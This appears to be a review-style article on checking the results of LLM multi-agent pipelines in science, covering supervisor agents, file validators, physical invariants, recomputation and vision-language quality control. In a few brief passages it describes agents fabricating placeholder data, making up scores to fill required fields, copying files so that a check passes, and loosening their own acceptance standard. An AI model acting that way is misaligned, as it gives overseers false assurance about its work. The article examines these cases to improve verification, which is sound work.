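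Flags like PANGAEA-GPT's would prevent some of these errors, because a particle-tracking file is the same kind of file whether the user asks for an "analysis" or a "job". They don't help when two specialists read the same kind of data. PANGAEA-GPT's biodiversity and dataframe agents both work on tables, so the supervisor still has to interpret the user's request to choose between them. Pantiukhin and colleagues tested the analysis part of the system on four scenarios, too few to estimate how often the supervisor chooses the wrong agent.

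The supervisor has been called a single point of failure. If it sends a comparison of gridded data to the dataframe agent, the agents that follow cannot detect the mistake. The dataframe agent might crash on the unfamiliar format, which would at least be visible. It would be worse if the agent flattened the grid into a table and returned a number.

A user who knows the specialist agents can sometimes rescue a badly routed task. Four scientists each gave the catalyst assistant a task from their own work, and it completed three. In the fourth, the supervisor failed to reach the hypothesis agent, but because the failure was obvious, the scientist was able to select that agent by hand and get the desired result.

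### Watching agents while they run

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built a supervisor of the monitoring kind. Their SupervisorAgent attaches to an existing team of agents and leaves the team's own planning alone. After each action, a filter made of ordinary code decides whether the supervisor should look at it. The filter calls the supervisor when:

- a specialist hands in its final report;
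- an action produces an explicit error;
- an agent may be stuck, which the filter tests at every eighth step and whenever the last five tool calls are identical;
- a tool returns more than 3,000 characters.

In all other cases, the action goes through without a language model reading it. When the filter calls the supervisor, the supervisor reads the overall task, the agent's own task and its recent actions. Depending on the trigger, it can let the agent carry on, add a hint, replace the tool's output with a cleaned-up version, or send another agent to verify a fact.

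Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor mainly on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. Each question has one clear answer, and many require web searches or reading files. They measured use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. On Level 2, the middle level of difficulty, the supervisor reduced average use per task by 35%, from about 620,000 tokens to 405,000, counting the supervisor's own tokens.

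| GAIA level | Correct without supervisor | Correct with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.3% | 62.3% | −13% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 51.2% | −35% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 26.9% | −29% |
| All | 50.9% | 50.9% | −30% |

The agents did not become more accurate overall. They answered two fewer questions correctly on Level 2 and two more on Level 3, and chance could explain both changes. GAIA questions have known answers, so a confident wrong answer lowers the score as much as a crash does. If the monitor had caught many silent failures, overall accuracy should have risen. About half the questions still ended without a correct answer. In some of these, the agent admitted it had failed, but the accuracy figure does not separate those cases from silent failures.

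The experiment supports using SupervisorAgent to save money, although tasks took 37% longer. It provides no evidence that SupervisorAgent would make a scientific pipeline's results more valid. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, and a stronger monitoring model might detect more problems, but only in the actions that the filter passes to it.

The triggers explain much of this result, because they detect signs of trouble and a silent failure may not produce any. In one GAIA task, the agents had to identify the maker of a dog harness in a photograph and find a story on the maker's website. Without the supervisor, they searched the site of a company called RC Pets, paged down repeatedly and gave up. With the supervisor, they found the story on the site of another company, Ruffwear. The unsupervised agents had therefore apparently been searching the wrong site from the start, although Lin and colleagues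 attribute their failure to the paging.

The interventions listed for the supervised run shorten outputs, advise an agent to search instead of paging, and condense a report. None of them corrects the brand, so the agents in that run probably recognised the harness on their own. The filter would miss a misidentified brand because it is only two words long, raises no error and need not cause repetition. It would miss a wrong reference genome or a wrong unit in the same way. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that strong models may trigger the supervisor too rarely, because their mistakes are subtle errors of logic.

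### Decisions based on reports instead of files

Both kinds of supervisor depend on summaries because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A study with 160 brain scans produces far more than that, so NEXUS instructs its data awareness agent to condense what it finds. PANGAEA-GPT compresses older exchanges into a summary that keeps variable names, file paths, dataset identifiers and intermediate results. That list doesn't include warnings or doubts, and a summarising model could easily leave them out as unimportant.

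In the NEXUS run on ADHD-200, a small error apparently let two people's scans through to processing without a quality control verdict. The quality control agent judged the raw scans of 158 of the 160 people, passing 134 and failing 24. The supervisor then told the processing agent to process everyone the check had not excluded, which came to 136 people. A later check removed only one of them, so at least one of the two people without a verdict ended up in the data used to train the classifier. Han and colleagues' overview of runs lists all 136 as having passed.

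Two unjudged scans would hardly change a classifier trained on 135 people, but the mistake shows how a report can mislead a supervisor that never opens the underlying list. "24 failed" is correct, but a supervisor could easily conclude from it that everyone else was fine. A table with one row per person would have had two empty cells. Adding the report's 134 and 24 would also have revealed the problem.

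Condensing can be much more drastic, as in the dog-harness task, where SupervisorAgent cut a specialist's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438 before the managing agent saw it. The short version gave the answer, a quotation and an assurance that the details had been confirmed. The summary was good, but the managing agent could not have known that from the summary alone. Lin and colleagues warn that the supervisor may omit or invent important details when condensing very long outputs, some of which exceeded 200,000 characters.

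Their ablation weakly suggests that this matters. When they switched off error correction but kept condensing and hints, accuracy fell to 47.9%, below that of the team without any supervisor. Lost information is one possible explanation, but the gap is only about five questions, and none of these studies measures how often a supervisor decides wrongly because a summary left something out.

The supervisor can avoid some of the risk by having another agent open the file before an important decision, using a path the specialist sends with its report. NEXUS does this when it sends new results to the quality control agent. The supervisor then bases its decision on a second report, which is an improvement if the second agent has looked at the images and not just the first report.

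### Why a completed plan is weak evidence

When a supervisor has checked off every step, it has confirmed only that each specialist agent reported success. How reliable those reports are depends on the criteria the specialists use. In NEXUS, the prompt tells the processing agent to judge success mainly by whether the expected files exist, because some imaging programs leave an empty log even when they work.

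The published runs show how little this criterion guarantees. The processing agent reported that the FSL pipeline had processed all ten trial scans successfully, but the quality control agent rejected all ten because the brains did not line up with the template. In the ADNI run, a pipeline with a different skull-stripping program finished on all ten scans without a crash, but the quality control agent rejected eight, mostly because the program had cut away too much. In both cases, the first report would have been no more favourable if the images had been good. These were the worst batches in the two runs, and the quality control agent can also be wrong.

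The catalyst assistant shows the same gap between completion and correctness on a larger scale. On ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, it completed 2,521 of 2,786 answers (90.5%), and 61% were correct. The 61% appears to cover only completed answers, since in general chemistry the share correct (93%) is higher than the share completed (87%). If so, roughly two in five completed answers were wrong. ChemBench mostly tests chemical knowledge, so this proportion may not hold for simulations.

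Completion becomes an even weaker sign that a run is sound as agents get better at recovering from crashes. In the earlier example of a ten-step pipeline, 74% of runs were free of silent faults and 26% contained at least one. Suppose sound runs always finish and half of the faulty ones crash later because of the fault. Then 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.13), or 85%, of finished runs are sound. If agents learn to work around crashes without removing the cause, and 95% of faulty runs finish too, that share falls to 75%, barely above the 74% for all runs. Recovery that removes the cause has the opposite effect, but an agent may log "error resolved" in either case.

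Some mistakes never cause a crash. In one PANGAEA-GPT scenario, the agents compared microplastic in the Weddell Sea with the speed of the surface current. They had samples from 34 stations but kept only the 21 that had some microplastic and a valid current speed, and found less plastic where the current was faster. The filter made sense for one plot, which used a logarithmic scale and so could not show zero. But the rank correlation can handle zeros, and stations without any plastic help show where plastic collects. Pantiukhin and colleagues call the result exploratory and draw no ecological conclusion from it. The analysis was still complete as a plan, and the agents had fixed every runtime error in all four scenarios.

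Better evidence has to come from outside the plan. Han and colleagues provide some by testing NEXUS's finished classifiers on 40 people whose scans the agents had never seen. On ADHD-200, NEXUS predicted the diagnosis correctly 65.4% of the time, against 57.0% for the best fixed workflow. On ADNI, the figures were 84.5% and 83.0%, a difference of less than one person. These scores make a gross failure of the whole pipeline unlikely on ADNI. They are less reassuring on ADHD-200, where guessing would be right half the time and every method did poorly. An alignment error that lowered accuracy by a few points there would have looked like the ordinary difficulty of the task.

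A test on new people also comes at the end, and many analyses have none. Pantiukhin and colleagues admit that their system can verify only that the code behind a result ran. It would not detect that a wrong coordinate system had shifted a dataset sideways, or that an agent had converted a unit that needed no conversion. They propose automatic checks for both errors, which would run independently of the supervisor's planning.

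## Checking output files with ordinary code

The automatic checks that Pantiukhin and colleagues propose would be validators. A validator takes little compute and returns the same result each time, but someone has to state the condition it tests. The easiest conditions to state have the least to do with science.

The table arranges six kinds of validator from weakest to strongest. The artifact is one person's brain scan after alignment to the template.

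| Validator | Test on the aligned scan | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The file is there and is not empty | A step that wrote nothing | Any file with something in it |
| 2. Format and folder | Name, location and header follow the standard | Misnamed, incomplete or unreadable files | Wrong content in the right format |
| 3. Provenance | The file's hash and the versions of its inputs match the record | Stale inputs and later changes | Errors made before the hash was taken |
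| 4. Counts, units and ranges | There is one image per person, with a plausible brain volume | Lost people, all-zero images, large unit errors | Wrong but plausible values |
| 5. Domain invariants | The brain lies where the template's brain lies | Results that break a known law or relationship | Errors that respect the law |
| 6. Recomputation | A second program puts the brain in the same place | Errors of one program or calculation | Errors that both calculations share |

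Weaker checks are still needed alongside stronger ones. For example, a second program that recomputes the alignment from yesterday's image will only confirm yesterday's result.

### A misaligned scan passes the first three checks

In a hypothetical case, the alignment program produces a poor match and leaves one person's brain image 20 millimetres too far forward, without raising an error.

The existence check passes because the program has saved an image. Snakemake offers this kind of check by letting a rule's author require that an output be non-empty or match a given checksum (a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file). A checksum only helps if the correct bytes are already known, as they are for a downloaded copy of the template but not for a newly aligned scan.

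The misaligned scan also passes the format check. Brain images usually come as NIfTI files, which start with a header that gives the image's dimensions and maps its grid to coordinates in space. The BIDS standard prescribes the file and folder names. An alignment program typically writes its result on the template's grid, for example 91 by 109 by 91 cells of 2 millimetres, even if the brain is in the wrong place on that grid. A misaligned scan can therefore have the same header as a well-aligned one.

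For the provenance check, the pipeline hashes the file when the program saves it and compares that hash with a new one later. The two match because nothing has changed the file. The record also accurately lists the right scan, the right template and the current version of the program.

Provenance checks are still useful because they catch stale inputs, such as yesterday's brain image. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that designs particle detectors by simulating them. Its software logs a hash of every input and output, along with the program versions, settings and random seeds. Comparing hashes can also raise false alarms. A compressed file may include the time it was compressed, so identical images from two runs can have different hashes.

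### NeuroAgent's loop

Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAgent*, describe a brain-imaging system that relies on the second kind of check to decide when a step is complete. NeuroAgent prepares several types of scan for Alzheimer's research. A planning agent works out which steps the study needs and in what order, and a specialist agent for each type of scan carries them out in a loop called Generate-Execute-Validate:

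1. **Generate.** The agent writes a Python script that calls established imaging software, such as FreeSurfer or FSL, on the files available so far.
2. **Execute.** The harness runs the script in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer.
3. **Repair.** If the script fails, the harness adds the error log to the agent's next prompt. The agent changes the script, for instance by correcting a path or a parameter, and the harness runs it again until it works or reaches the retry limit.
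4. **Validate.** Once a script has run without an error, a validator compares the output folder with a schema that covers such things as file names and header properties. If something is missing, the validator rejects the folder and returns a message describing the defect, and the agent has to write new code.
5. **Complete.** The harness marks the step as complete only when the folder meets the schema.

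A human takes over the failures that the loop cannot resolve.

The validation stage is better than trusting a script because it ended normally. FreeSurfer, for example, produces a folder of files per person, and one that a later step needs may be missing. Zhong and colleagues introduce this stage with the remark that "Success in execution does not imply correctness in science", but checking file names and headers reveals little about scientific correctness either. The misaligned scan would meet the schema on the first attempt, so the agent would never get a message to try again.

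NeuroAgent keeps a register of completed steps that later agents use to find the files they need. When it resumes an interrupted run, it skips those steps. A misaligned image that has passed the check once will therefore stay in use unless something outside the loop removes it.

If a schema checks only that a file with a certain name exists, an agent repairing a failed alignment can pass the check by copying the unaligned image to that name.

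### What NeuroAgent's 84.8% measures

Zhong and colleagues report 84.8% "end-to-end preprocessing step correctness" for the strongest language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B. The figure comes from 33 test cases covering 11 processing steps. In each case, the model wrote a script that had to pass five checks.

| Check on the script | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| The code is valid Python | 100% | 100% |
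| It imports and calls the right tool | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| It reads from the right folder | 97.0% | 100% |
| It writes to the right folder | 97.0% | 100% |
| It meets the rules for that step, such as BIDS file names | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| All five | 84.8% | 72.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B passed all five checks in 28 of 33 cases (85%). If these were a random sample of such tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 93%. The paper's conclusion instead gives 72.7%, which is the score of GPT-OSS and two other models.

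None of the five checks involves an image. A script that runs the right alignment program on the right file gets full marks, even if its settings make the program fail on that brain. So the 84.8% doesn't measure the share of scans that NeuroAgent processes correctly. That share could be lower, because a correct script can produce a bad image, or higher, because the loop allows another attempt after a script fails. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many bad outputs the validator rejects.

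A second, smaller benchmark comes closer to testing content. In eight cases, the models had to write code that builds a table listing each person's images by date. Zhong and colleagues ran the code on a simulated folder and compared the result with a reference table. With GPT-OSS, every path in the tables led to an existing file and no entry appeared twice, but only four of the eight tables were correct. No model got more than four right. Eight cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a table can pass checks for missing files and duplicate entries and still be wrong.

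Zhong and colleagues also point to results further down the pipeline. Their classifier, which used four kinds of data, reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning it would rank a random Alzheimer's patient above a random healthy person 95% of the time. Unless the classifier relied mainly on the clinical data, most of the images must be usable. But a handful of misaligned scans among 1,470 people would hardly change the score.

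In another test, the agent found the expected thinning of the cortex in Alzheimer's disease. The thickness values came from a summary table labelled UCSF (University of California, San Francisco), so the test probably checked the agent's statistics rather than NeuroAgent's image processing. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding quality-control tools for each type of scan.

### Structured handoffs and scientific contracts

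Format checks can also cover what agents pass to each other. Menzo and colleagues use the term "structured handoff" for high-energy physics systems whose agents write their own analysis code but have to hand over the results in a fixed form. They list seven such systems, including DarkAgents, whose agents exchange files in JSON, a text format with named fields.

A structured handoff for the aligned scan might require a person's identifier, a file path, the template's name and an alignment score. If the template's name were missing, the handoff would fail immediately instead of three steps later. The next agent also wouldn't have to guess the template from prose. However, the scan can still be misaligned even when every required field is present.

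Menzo and colleagues propose machine-readable "scientific contracts". Each program would declare what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, including units, reference frames and normalisation. At every handoff, a checker would compare the first program's guarantees with the next program's requirements and return one of four verdicts: compatible, convertible with a registered adapter, incompatible or unresolved.

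The two genomics programs used different versions of the human reference genome. If the first declared that its positions used the older version and the second declared that it required the newer one, the checker would find the conflict before the second program ran. If the first declared nothing, the checker would return "unresolved", so the missing declaration would at least be visible.

According to Menzo and colleagues, no shared framework of this kind exists yet for agents in high-energy physics. A contract would also depend on the declarations being true, and a faulty program could output wrong positions with the correct label.

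They recommend stagewise checks for a different purpose, grading agents on benchmarks. A grader examines the assumptions, the intermediate calculations, each stage of simulation and data processing, and the final result, which helps locate where a long analysis went wrong. The comparison has to suit the artifact. A number needs a tolerance, whereas a formula or a distribution needs a different test.

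A benchmark has the correct answers for these comparisons, hidden from the agent. In a real analysis, developers can put checks at the same points but have to replace the correct answer with a weaker condition that any correct answer would meet.

*Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these weaker conditions from tests of form. The SciMaster software coordinates agents in many sciences and decides at validation gates whether to accept a result. Interface-level checks look for violations of schemas and constraints, while domain-level checks test scientific consistency, numerical stability or experimental feasibility.

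SciMaster's agents run different domain-level checks. PDEMaster, which solves differential equations, tests whether the boundary conditions are consistent before starting a simulation. FlowXMaster, which simulates fluid flow, tests the mesh that divides space into small cells. PharmMaster extracts molecules from patents and filters out chemically invalid structures before searching for matches.

A software engineer can write an interface check that works in any field, but a chemist has to write the filter for molecules. That filter would still let through a wrong isomer, because an isomer is a valid molecule. Zhang and colleagues report the benefits of their agents mainly as time saved, such as a patent survey that took less than a day instead of about ten. These figures don't measure how many wrong results the checks stopped.

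### Counts, units and ranges

Simple tests of the numbers in a file can catch many of agents' mistakes. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor agent and a coding agent carry out parts of a Higgs boson analysis, with Snakemake ordering the steps. They ran each of three stages 219 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the outputs with reference solutions. Of the 657 runs, 175 failed.

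Gendreau-Distler and colleagues assigned each failure one main cause. They didn't test validators on these outputs, so the right-hand column lists the simplest check that should catch each cause.

| Main cause | Failed runs | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|
| All data weights were zero | 41 | Range: at least one weight is not zero |
| An intermediate file was not found | 36 | Existence |
| The agent called a function wrongly | 30 | Often none, because the code crashes |
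| The code ran but did the wrong thing | 28 | Domain invariant or recomputation |
| The agent made up placeholder data | 23 | Provenance: the step read the real data |
| The agent used a wrong name for a data column | 9 | Often none, because the code crashes |
| Other | 8 | Unclear |

A weight is the amount that one simulated collision contributes to the total, so if all weights are zero, the simulated signal disappears. Writing zeros to a file doesn't raise an error, so it didn't trigger the agents' self-correction loop, which starts from an error message. A single line of code would have caught all 41 cases, which made up 44% of the failures in data preparation.

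Made-up data are harder to catch with ordinary code because an agent can invent numbers within any range the code checks. A provenance record can reveal them if it shows that the step never opened the real file.

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The comparison also required each output to match the reference exactly, so a different but equally valid answer may have counted as a failure.

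Counts are useful whenever a step should keep, drop or combine a known number of items. In the NEXUS run described earlier, a count would have revealed the two people without a verdict. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent may silently drop low-quality DNA fragments and so lose coverage of part of the genome. Counting the fragments before and after the step would reveal the loss, but someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

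Range checks catch large errors better than small ones. In the cosmology tests, even a very wide range would have excluded the curve that was wrong by a factor of about 100,000, but it would have missed the estimates of stars' speeds that were about 5% too high. The misaligned scan also passes, because moving a brain forward doesn't change its volume or brightness.

### Physical laws and other invariants

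A domain invariant is a relationship that every correct result must satisfy, whatever its exact value. GRACE takes its invariants from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, which contains textbook physics but no results from particular experiments. For simulated detectors that work by collecting light, a verifier checks, among other things, that:

- the detector does not register more photons (particles of light) than the material produced;
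- the amount of light rises in proportion to the energy deposited;
- the energy resolution is no better than statistics allow;
- the light yield is within a factor of two of the expected value.

In liquid argon, one megaelectronvolt (MeV) of deposited energy produces about 40,000 photons. One of GRACE's simulated detectors registered about 1,480 per MeV, which is physically possible. The first rule would catch a faulty simulation that registered 50,000 per MeV, but not one that registered 14,800, which is ten times too high. The verifier therefore also needs the last rule, which depends on a good prediction of the yield.

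Genetics has similar rules. A child inherits one copy of most genes from each parent, so nearly all of the child's variants should also appear in a parent. The agent in Corpas and colleagues' worked example tests for violations of this rule to find new mutations. Very many violations would more likely mean someone had mixed up the samples.

An aligned brain has to lie where the template's brain lies, and a validator can measure this as the share of their volume that overlaps. To estimate the effect of a shift, treat both brains as identical ellipsoids of length *L*, one of them moved by a distance *d* along its length. The overlap is then

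1 − 1.5(*d*/*L*) + 0.5(*d*/*L*)³

Shifting a brain 170 millimetres long by 20 millimetres leaves an overlap of about 82%. A validator that requires at least 90% would reject this misaligned scan, which passed all the earlier checks.

With a shift of 3 millimetres, though, the overlap is about 97% and the scan passes. The cortex is about 2 to 4 millimetres thick, so in many places the measurement for a cortical region would come largely from the tissue next to it. Raising the threshold to 98% would catch this scan but would probably also reject well-aligned scans of unusually shaped brains, so the right threshold depends on the study.

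### Calculating the result twice

Recomputation needs only a second way to obtain the result, not a law that the result must obey. In the simplest case, the validator repeats a calculation from numbers already in the file. A table in Hill and Ryoo shows how useful this can be. GRACE's agent simulated three crystals for measuring electron energy and reported the resolution of each at three energies. Resolution is the relative spread of the measurements, so lower values are better. The last column contains the plain average of each row.

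| Crystal | 0.5 GeV | 2 GeV | 5 GeV | Published average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bismuth germanate | 2.63% | 2.17% | 2.20% | 2.20% | 2.33% |
| Lead tungstate | 3.30% | 1.49% | 0.95% | 2.26% | 1.91% |
| Caesium iodide | 3.12% | 1.95% | 1.35% | 2.25% | 2.14% |

The published averages don't match the values in their rows, and recomputing them reverses the ranking of the crystals, moving lead tungstate from worst to best. The agent chose lead tungstate despite its published average, because of its performance at high energies. It then reported that a different detector shape improved the average resolution by 38.7%, to 1.38%. Measured against the recomputed average, the improvement is about 28%.

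The published averages may include energies that the table leaves out, but the 1.38% figure is a plain average over the same three energies. All 22 tool calls in this run succeeded.

The pipeline needs a second program to find errors in the simulation, because repeating the arithmetic cannot reveal them. In the genetics example from Corpas and colleagues, the agent looks for variants with two programs, GATK HaplotypeCaller and DeepVariant, and compares the results. The example is an illustration without measurements, so it doesn't show how many errors the comparison would catch. Both programs also start from the same alignment of DNA fragments to the reference genome. If that alignment is wrong, both may well report the same false variants.

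The misaligned scan would probably fail such a test. A second alignment program with a different method might place the brain correctly, and the two results would then differ by about 20 millimetres. That difference would show that at least one result was wrong, but not which. If skull stripping had already removed part of the frontal lobe, both programs would receive the same damaged image and might stretch it in much the same way, so the test could miss the error.

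### Errors that no one has declared

GRACE's results contain a likely example of a missing rule. In a simulated muon detector, the agent reported that muons (heavy relatives of the electron) deposited 62.29 MeV at an energy of 5 GeV and 622.90 MeV at 50 GeV. This tenfold increase, which Hill and Ryoo present as the expected behaviour, is implausible because both groups of muons crossed the same detector, and at these energies a muon's energy loss in a given thickness of iron rises only somewhat with its energy. A factor of exactly ten looks more like a scaling step in the analysis than the result of two simulations.

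The verifier rules that Hill and Ryoo describe mostly concern light. A rule for muon energy loss would have been easy to write, but someone would have had to think of it first. All 20 tool calls in this run also succeeded.

If a conversion program swaps left and right in a brain scan, the error could pass all six kinds of check. The mirrored brain still overlaps the template almost perfectly because brains are nearly symmetrical, and a second alignment program that starts from the mirrored file will agree with the first. Every region on the left then gets the values of the matching region on the right. Some laboratories guard against this by taping a vitamin E capsule, which shows up in the scan, to one side of the head. A validator can look for the capsule, but only if the laboratory anticipated the problem before the scan.

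Developers can at least test whether a validator catches the errors they foresaw. Corpas and colleagues want every analysis routine tested with empty files, malformed data and unusual cases before anyone uses it for research. The same approach works for validators. For example, a developer can shift a good scan by 3, 10 and 20 millimetres and see which copies the validator rejects.

Having an agent write the conditions doesn't solve the problem. GRACE's planning module, also based on a language model, writes success criteria for each step. If the model misinterprets a step, its criteria may contain the same error.

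A validator with the right condition can also miss an error if it checks an agent's report instead of the output file. Suppose the structured handoff for the aligned scan contains an alignment score of 0.97, and the validator requires at least 0.90. If the alignment agent wrote the score, it may have copied the number from an earlier run or made it up to fill a required field. To test the scan, the validator has to open the image and calculate the overlap itself.

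## Quality control by a language model

Some faults are easy to see but hard to express as a condition. Tissue segmentation, for example, labels every point in a brain scan as grey matter, white matter or fluid. When it goes wrong, the grey matter may break up into speckles that a trained person recognises at a glance. A validator would struggle to catch this, because the tissue volumes can be normal, every label is permitted, and even healthy cortex is intricately folded. A quality-control (QC) agent can work from a few example pictures and advice an expert would give a new colleague, such as "the boundary should follow the folds without gaps". It can also compare things that have no common format, such as a sentence in a report and the code behind it.

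However, nobody has written down exactly what the agent tests. It may judge the same file differently on another day, and it can give a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. Before relying on it, developers need to know its sensitivity (the share of faulty artifacts it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound artifacts it flags).

### How NEXUS judges a scan

Han and colleagues describe the judgment of NEXUS's QC agent with a formula:

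(y, e) = J(x, φ(x), v(x))

The artifact *x* is a file, such as a skull-stripped brain image, φ(*x*) is a set of measurements calculated from it, and *v*(*x*) is a picture drawn from it. The agent's judgment *J* uses all three to produce a verdict *y*, which is either pass or fail, and the evidence *e* for that verdict.

For a large cohort, the agent works through these stages for each processing step:

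1. **Measure every scan.** For raw anatomical scans, an established program called MRIQC supplies more than 60 metrics, including measures of noise and blur. For skull stripping there is only one, the volume of the brain. For tissue segmentation, the agent uses the volume of each tissue, and for alignment, it uses measures of how closely the scan matches the template.
2. **Screen for outliers.** The agent compares the scans with each other and flags the unusual ones, for instance the most abnormal 15% at that step.
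3. **Draw the flagged scans.** A ready-made function produces a three-by-three grid of slices from different directions, with a coloured outline that shows where the program placed the edge of the brain or tissue.
4. **Inspect the pictures.** A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives the picture with scoring criteria and examples of good and bad results. It can crop the picture and zoom in several times before it answers.
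5. **Give a verdict.** The model accepts or rejects the scan. The agent then combines the verdicts from all steps and tells the supervisor which people failed and where.

The agent must use ready-made functions for all measurements instead of writing its own, which removes one opportunity to make up a number. In the published ADNI run, it checked 157 people's processed scans this way and rejected 13, mostly for fragmented or noisy tissue segmentation. One scan failed at all three steps.

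In the formula, every verdict comes with evidence, but the inspection function requires a reason only when the model rejects a scan. Someone who later checks why a bad scan passed may therefore find only the word "acceptable". A log of the regions the model enlarged would be more useful than a written reason, because it would show whether the model had inspected the damaged area.

### Scans that the vision-language model never sees

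At the full-cohort stage, a scan that the screen doesn't flag passes without visual inspection. The agent rejects a bad scan only if the screen flags it and the vision-language model then detects the fault. If the screen flags 75% of bad scans and the model detects the fault in 90% of those, the agent catches about 68% of bad scans (0.75 × 0.90). A better model could raise this to at most 75%.

A serious fault in skull stripping can escape the screen. Suppose a person has a large brain of 1,450 millilitres and the program cuts away 150 millilitres of the frontal lobe. The remaining 1,300 millilitres is an ordinary adult brain volume, so the scan isn't an outlier. The agent misses the fault because it never renders an image, where the missing tissue would be obvious.

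Flagging a fixed share of scans also limits how many bad segmentations a screen can catch. In Han and colleagues' comparison with human raters, one rater rejected 47 of 160 tissue segmentations, or 29%. In a cohort with that rate of bad segmentations, a screen that flags 15% would miss nearly half of them even if every one it flagged was bad.

Outlier screening also works only if most scans are good. The FSL pipeline misaligned all ten trial scans consistently, so in a full cohort with the same fault, the misaligned scans would have looked normal compared with each other. NEXUS caught the problem because it inspects every scan in a small trial batch. A trial can still miss a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner. If that hospital contributed 10% of the people and the agents chose ten people at random, they would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of choosing nobody from it. Choosing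 at least one person from each hospital would avoid this.

Having the model inspect every picture would close these gaps, but it could produce many false alarms. For example, if 8 of 160 scans are bad and the model wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, inspecting them all will reject about 15 good scans. If the model inspects only 24 flagged scans, 6 of which are bad, it will wrongly reject about 2 good scans but never see the 2 bad scans that weren't flagged. As a compromise, a person could check a random sample of the unflagged scans. If a sample of 60 contains no bad scans, probably fewer than 5% of the unflagged scans are bad.

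### Agreement with three human raters

Han and colleagues compared the QC agent with people at seven checkpoints. They drew 160 cases per checkpoint from the five full runs, and three raters independently passed or failed every case. They then tested four methods on the same cases: metrics alone, a single look at the picture, inspection with zoom, and NEXUS's combination of metrics and inspection.

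They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects the share of cases on which two judges agree for the agreement expected by chance:

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two judges' pass rates. An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Han and colleagues preferred AC1 to the better-known kappa because most scans pass, and kappa can then be low even when two judges agree on nearly every case.

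The combined method agreed best with the raters at every checkpoint, and zooming in generally helped. Han and colleagues call the agreement "moderate" in their introduction and say in their conclusion that the QC "aligns well" with human assessment. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the average AC1 of a hypothetical checker that passes every scan, calculated from the raters' pass counts.

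| Checkpoint | Scans that raters 1, 2 and 3 passed (of 160) | Fewest cases on which the strictest and most lenient rater disagreed | AC1 of a checker that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200, raw scan | 138, 157, 158 | 20 | 0.94 |
| ADHD-200, functional to anatomical scan | 138, 114, 133 | 24 | 0.75 |
| ADHD-200, functional scan to template | 152, 155, 139 | 16 | 0.92 |
| ADNI, raw scan | 154, 155, 158 | 4 | 0.97 |
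| ADNI, skull stripping | 119, 145, 138 | 26 | 0.80 |
| ADNI, tissue segmentation | 113, 157, 145 | 44 | 0.83 |
| ADNI, anatomical scan to template | 146, 153, 152 | 7 | 0.94 |

A checker that passed every one of ADNI's raw scans without examining them would score an AC1 of 0.97, although its sensitivity to bad scans would be zero. Han and colleagues chose AC1 because it stays high when nearly all scans pass, but this also makes it a poor test of whether an agent finds the bad ones.

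If the combined method uses the same screen as the metrics-only method, it can reject only scans that the metrics-only method also rejects. Its better agreement with the raters then shows that visual inspection cleared many scans the screen had flagged unnecessarily, not that it found more faults. A more useful figure would be the agent's rejection rate among scans that at least two raters rejected.

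The raters also often disagreed with one another. For tissue segmentation, rater 1 rejected 47 cases and rater 2 rejected 3, so an agent could not have agreed closely with both. A laboratory would have to decide how much fragmentation is acceptable in its own analysis before grading an agent against human raters.

### The effect of excluding rejected scans

Han and colleagues also tested whether the agent's exclusions improved the final classifier. They reused the finished pipeline and training script from each run, put back everyone the agent had excluded, trained a new classifier and tested it on the same 40 unseen people. Performance fell significantly on ADHD-200, and accuracy and F1 (a score that balances missed and false diagnoses) fell more modestly on ADNI. They attribute the difference to ADHD-200's functional scans, which are noisier and which the agent excluded in greater numbers.

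Adding 25 to 34 excluded people back to the ADHD-200 training data made the classifier worse. More training data normally helps, so many of the excluded scans were probably bad. Small differences on ADNI mean little, though, because the test set had only 40 people.

The experiment probably understates the QC agent's contribution. The supervisor had also used the QC agent's verdicts to choose between pipelines, and the classifiers without QC filtering still used the pipeline the supervisor had chosen. If the QC agent had not rejected the badly aligned FSL scans, the supervisor might have used the FSL pipeline for every subject.

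Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the exclusions were scientifically sound. People with ADHD tend to move more in a scanner, so rejecting blurred scans may remove more patients than healthy people, or mainly the patients with the strongest symptoms. The classifier could then do well on a sample that no longer represents people with the condition. A table of exclusions by diagnosis and hospital would reveal an obvious imbalance.

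The number of exclusions was fairly stable across runs. Each ADNI run started from the same 160 raw scans and passed 155 to 158 of them, while the ADHD-200 runs passed 133 to 136. After processing, the ADNI runs kept 140 to 154 people, but by then they had used different pipelines. Runs with similar totals may also have excluded different people.

### A check agent that mostly checks form

A check agent may do much less than the one in NEXUS. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-agent system for analysing genetic and other molecular data. The agents plan the workflow, run each step, repair errors and check outputs. After each step, the check agent compares the output with the plan. It confirms that the expected files exist, are not empty and have the right format and name, all of which ordinary code could check.

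If a file fails its check, the check agent sends the problem to the debug agent. It can also change the plan so that later steps accept what the earlier step produced. This is convenient when a program has only used a different file name, but it lets the check agent alter the standard it is supposed to apply. Acharya and colleagues prevent this by fixing their contracts before the run.

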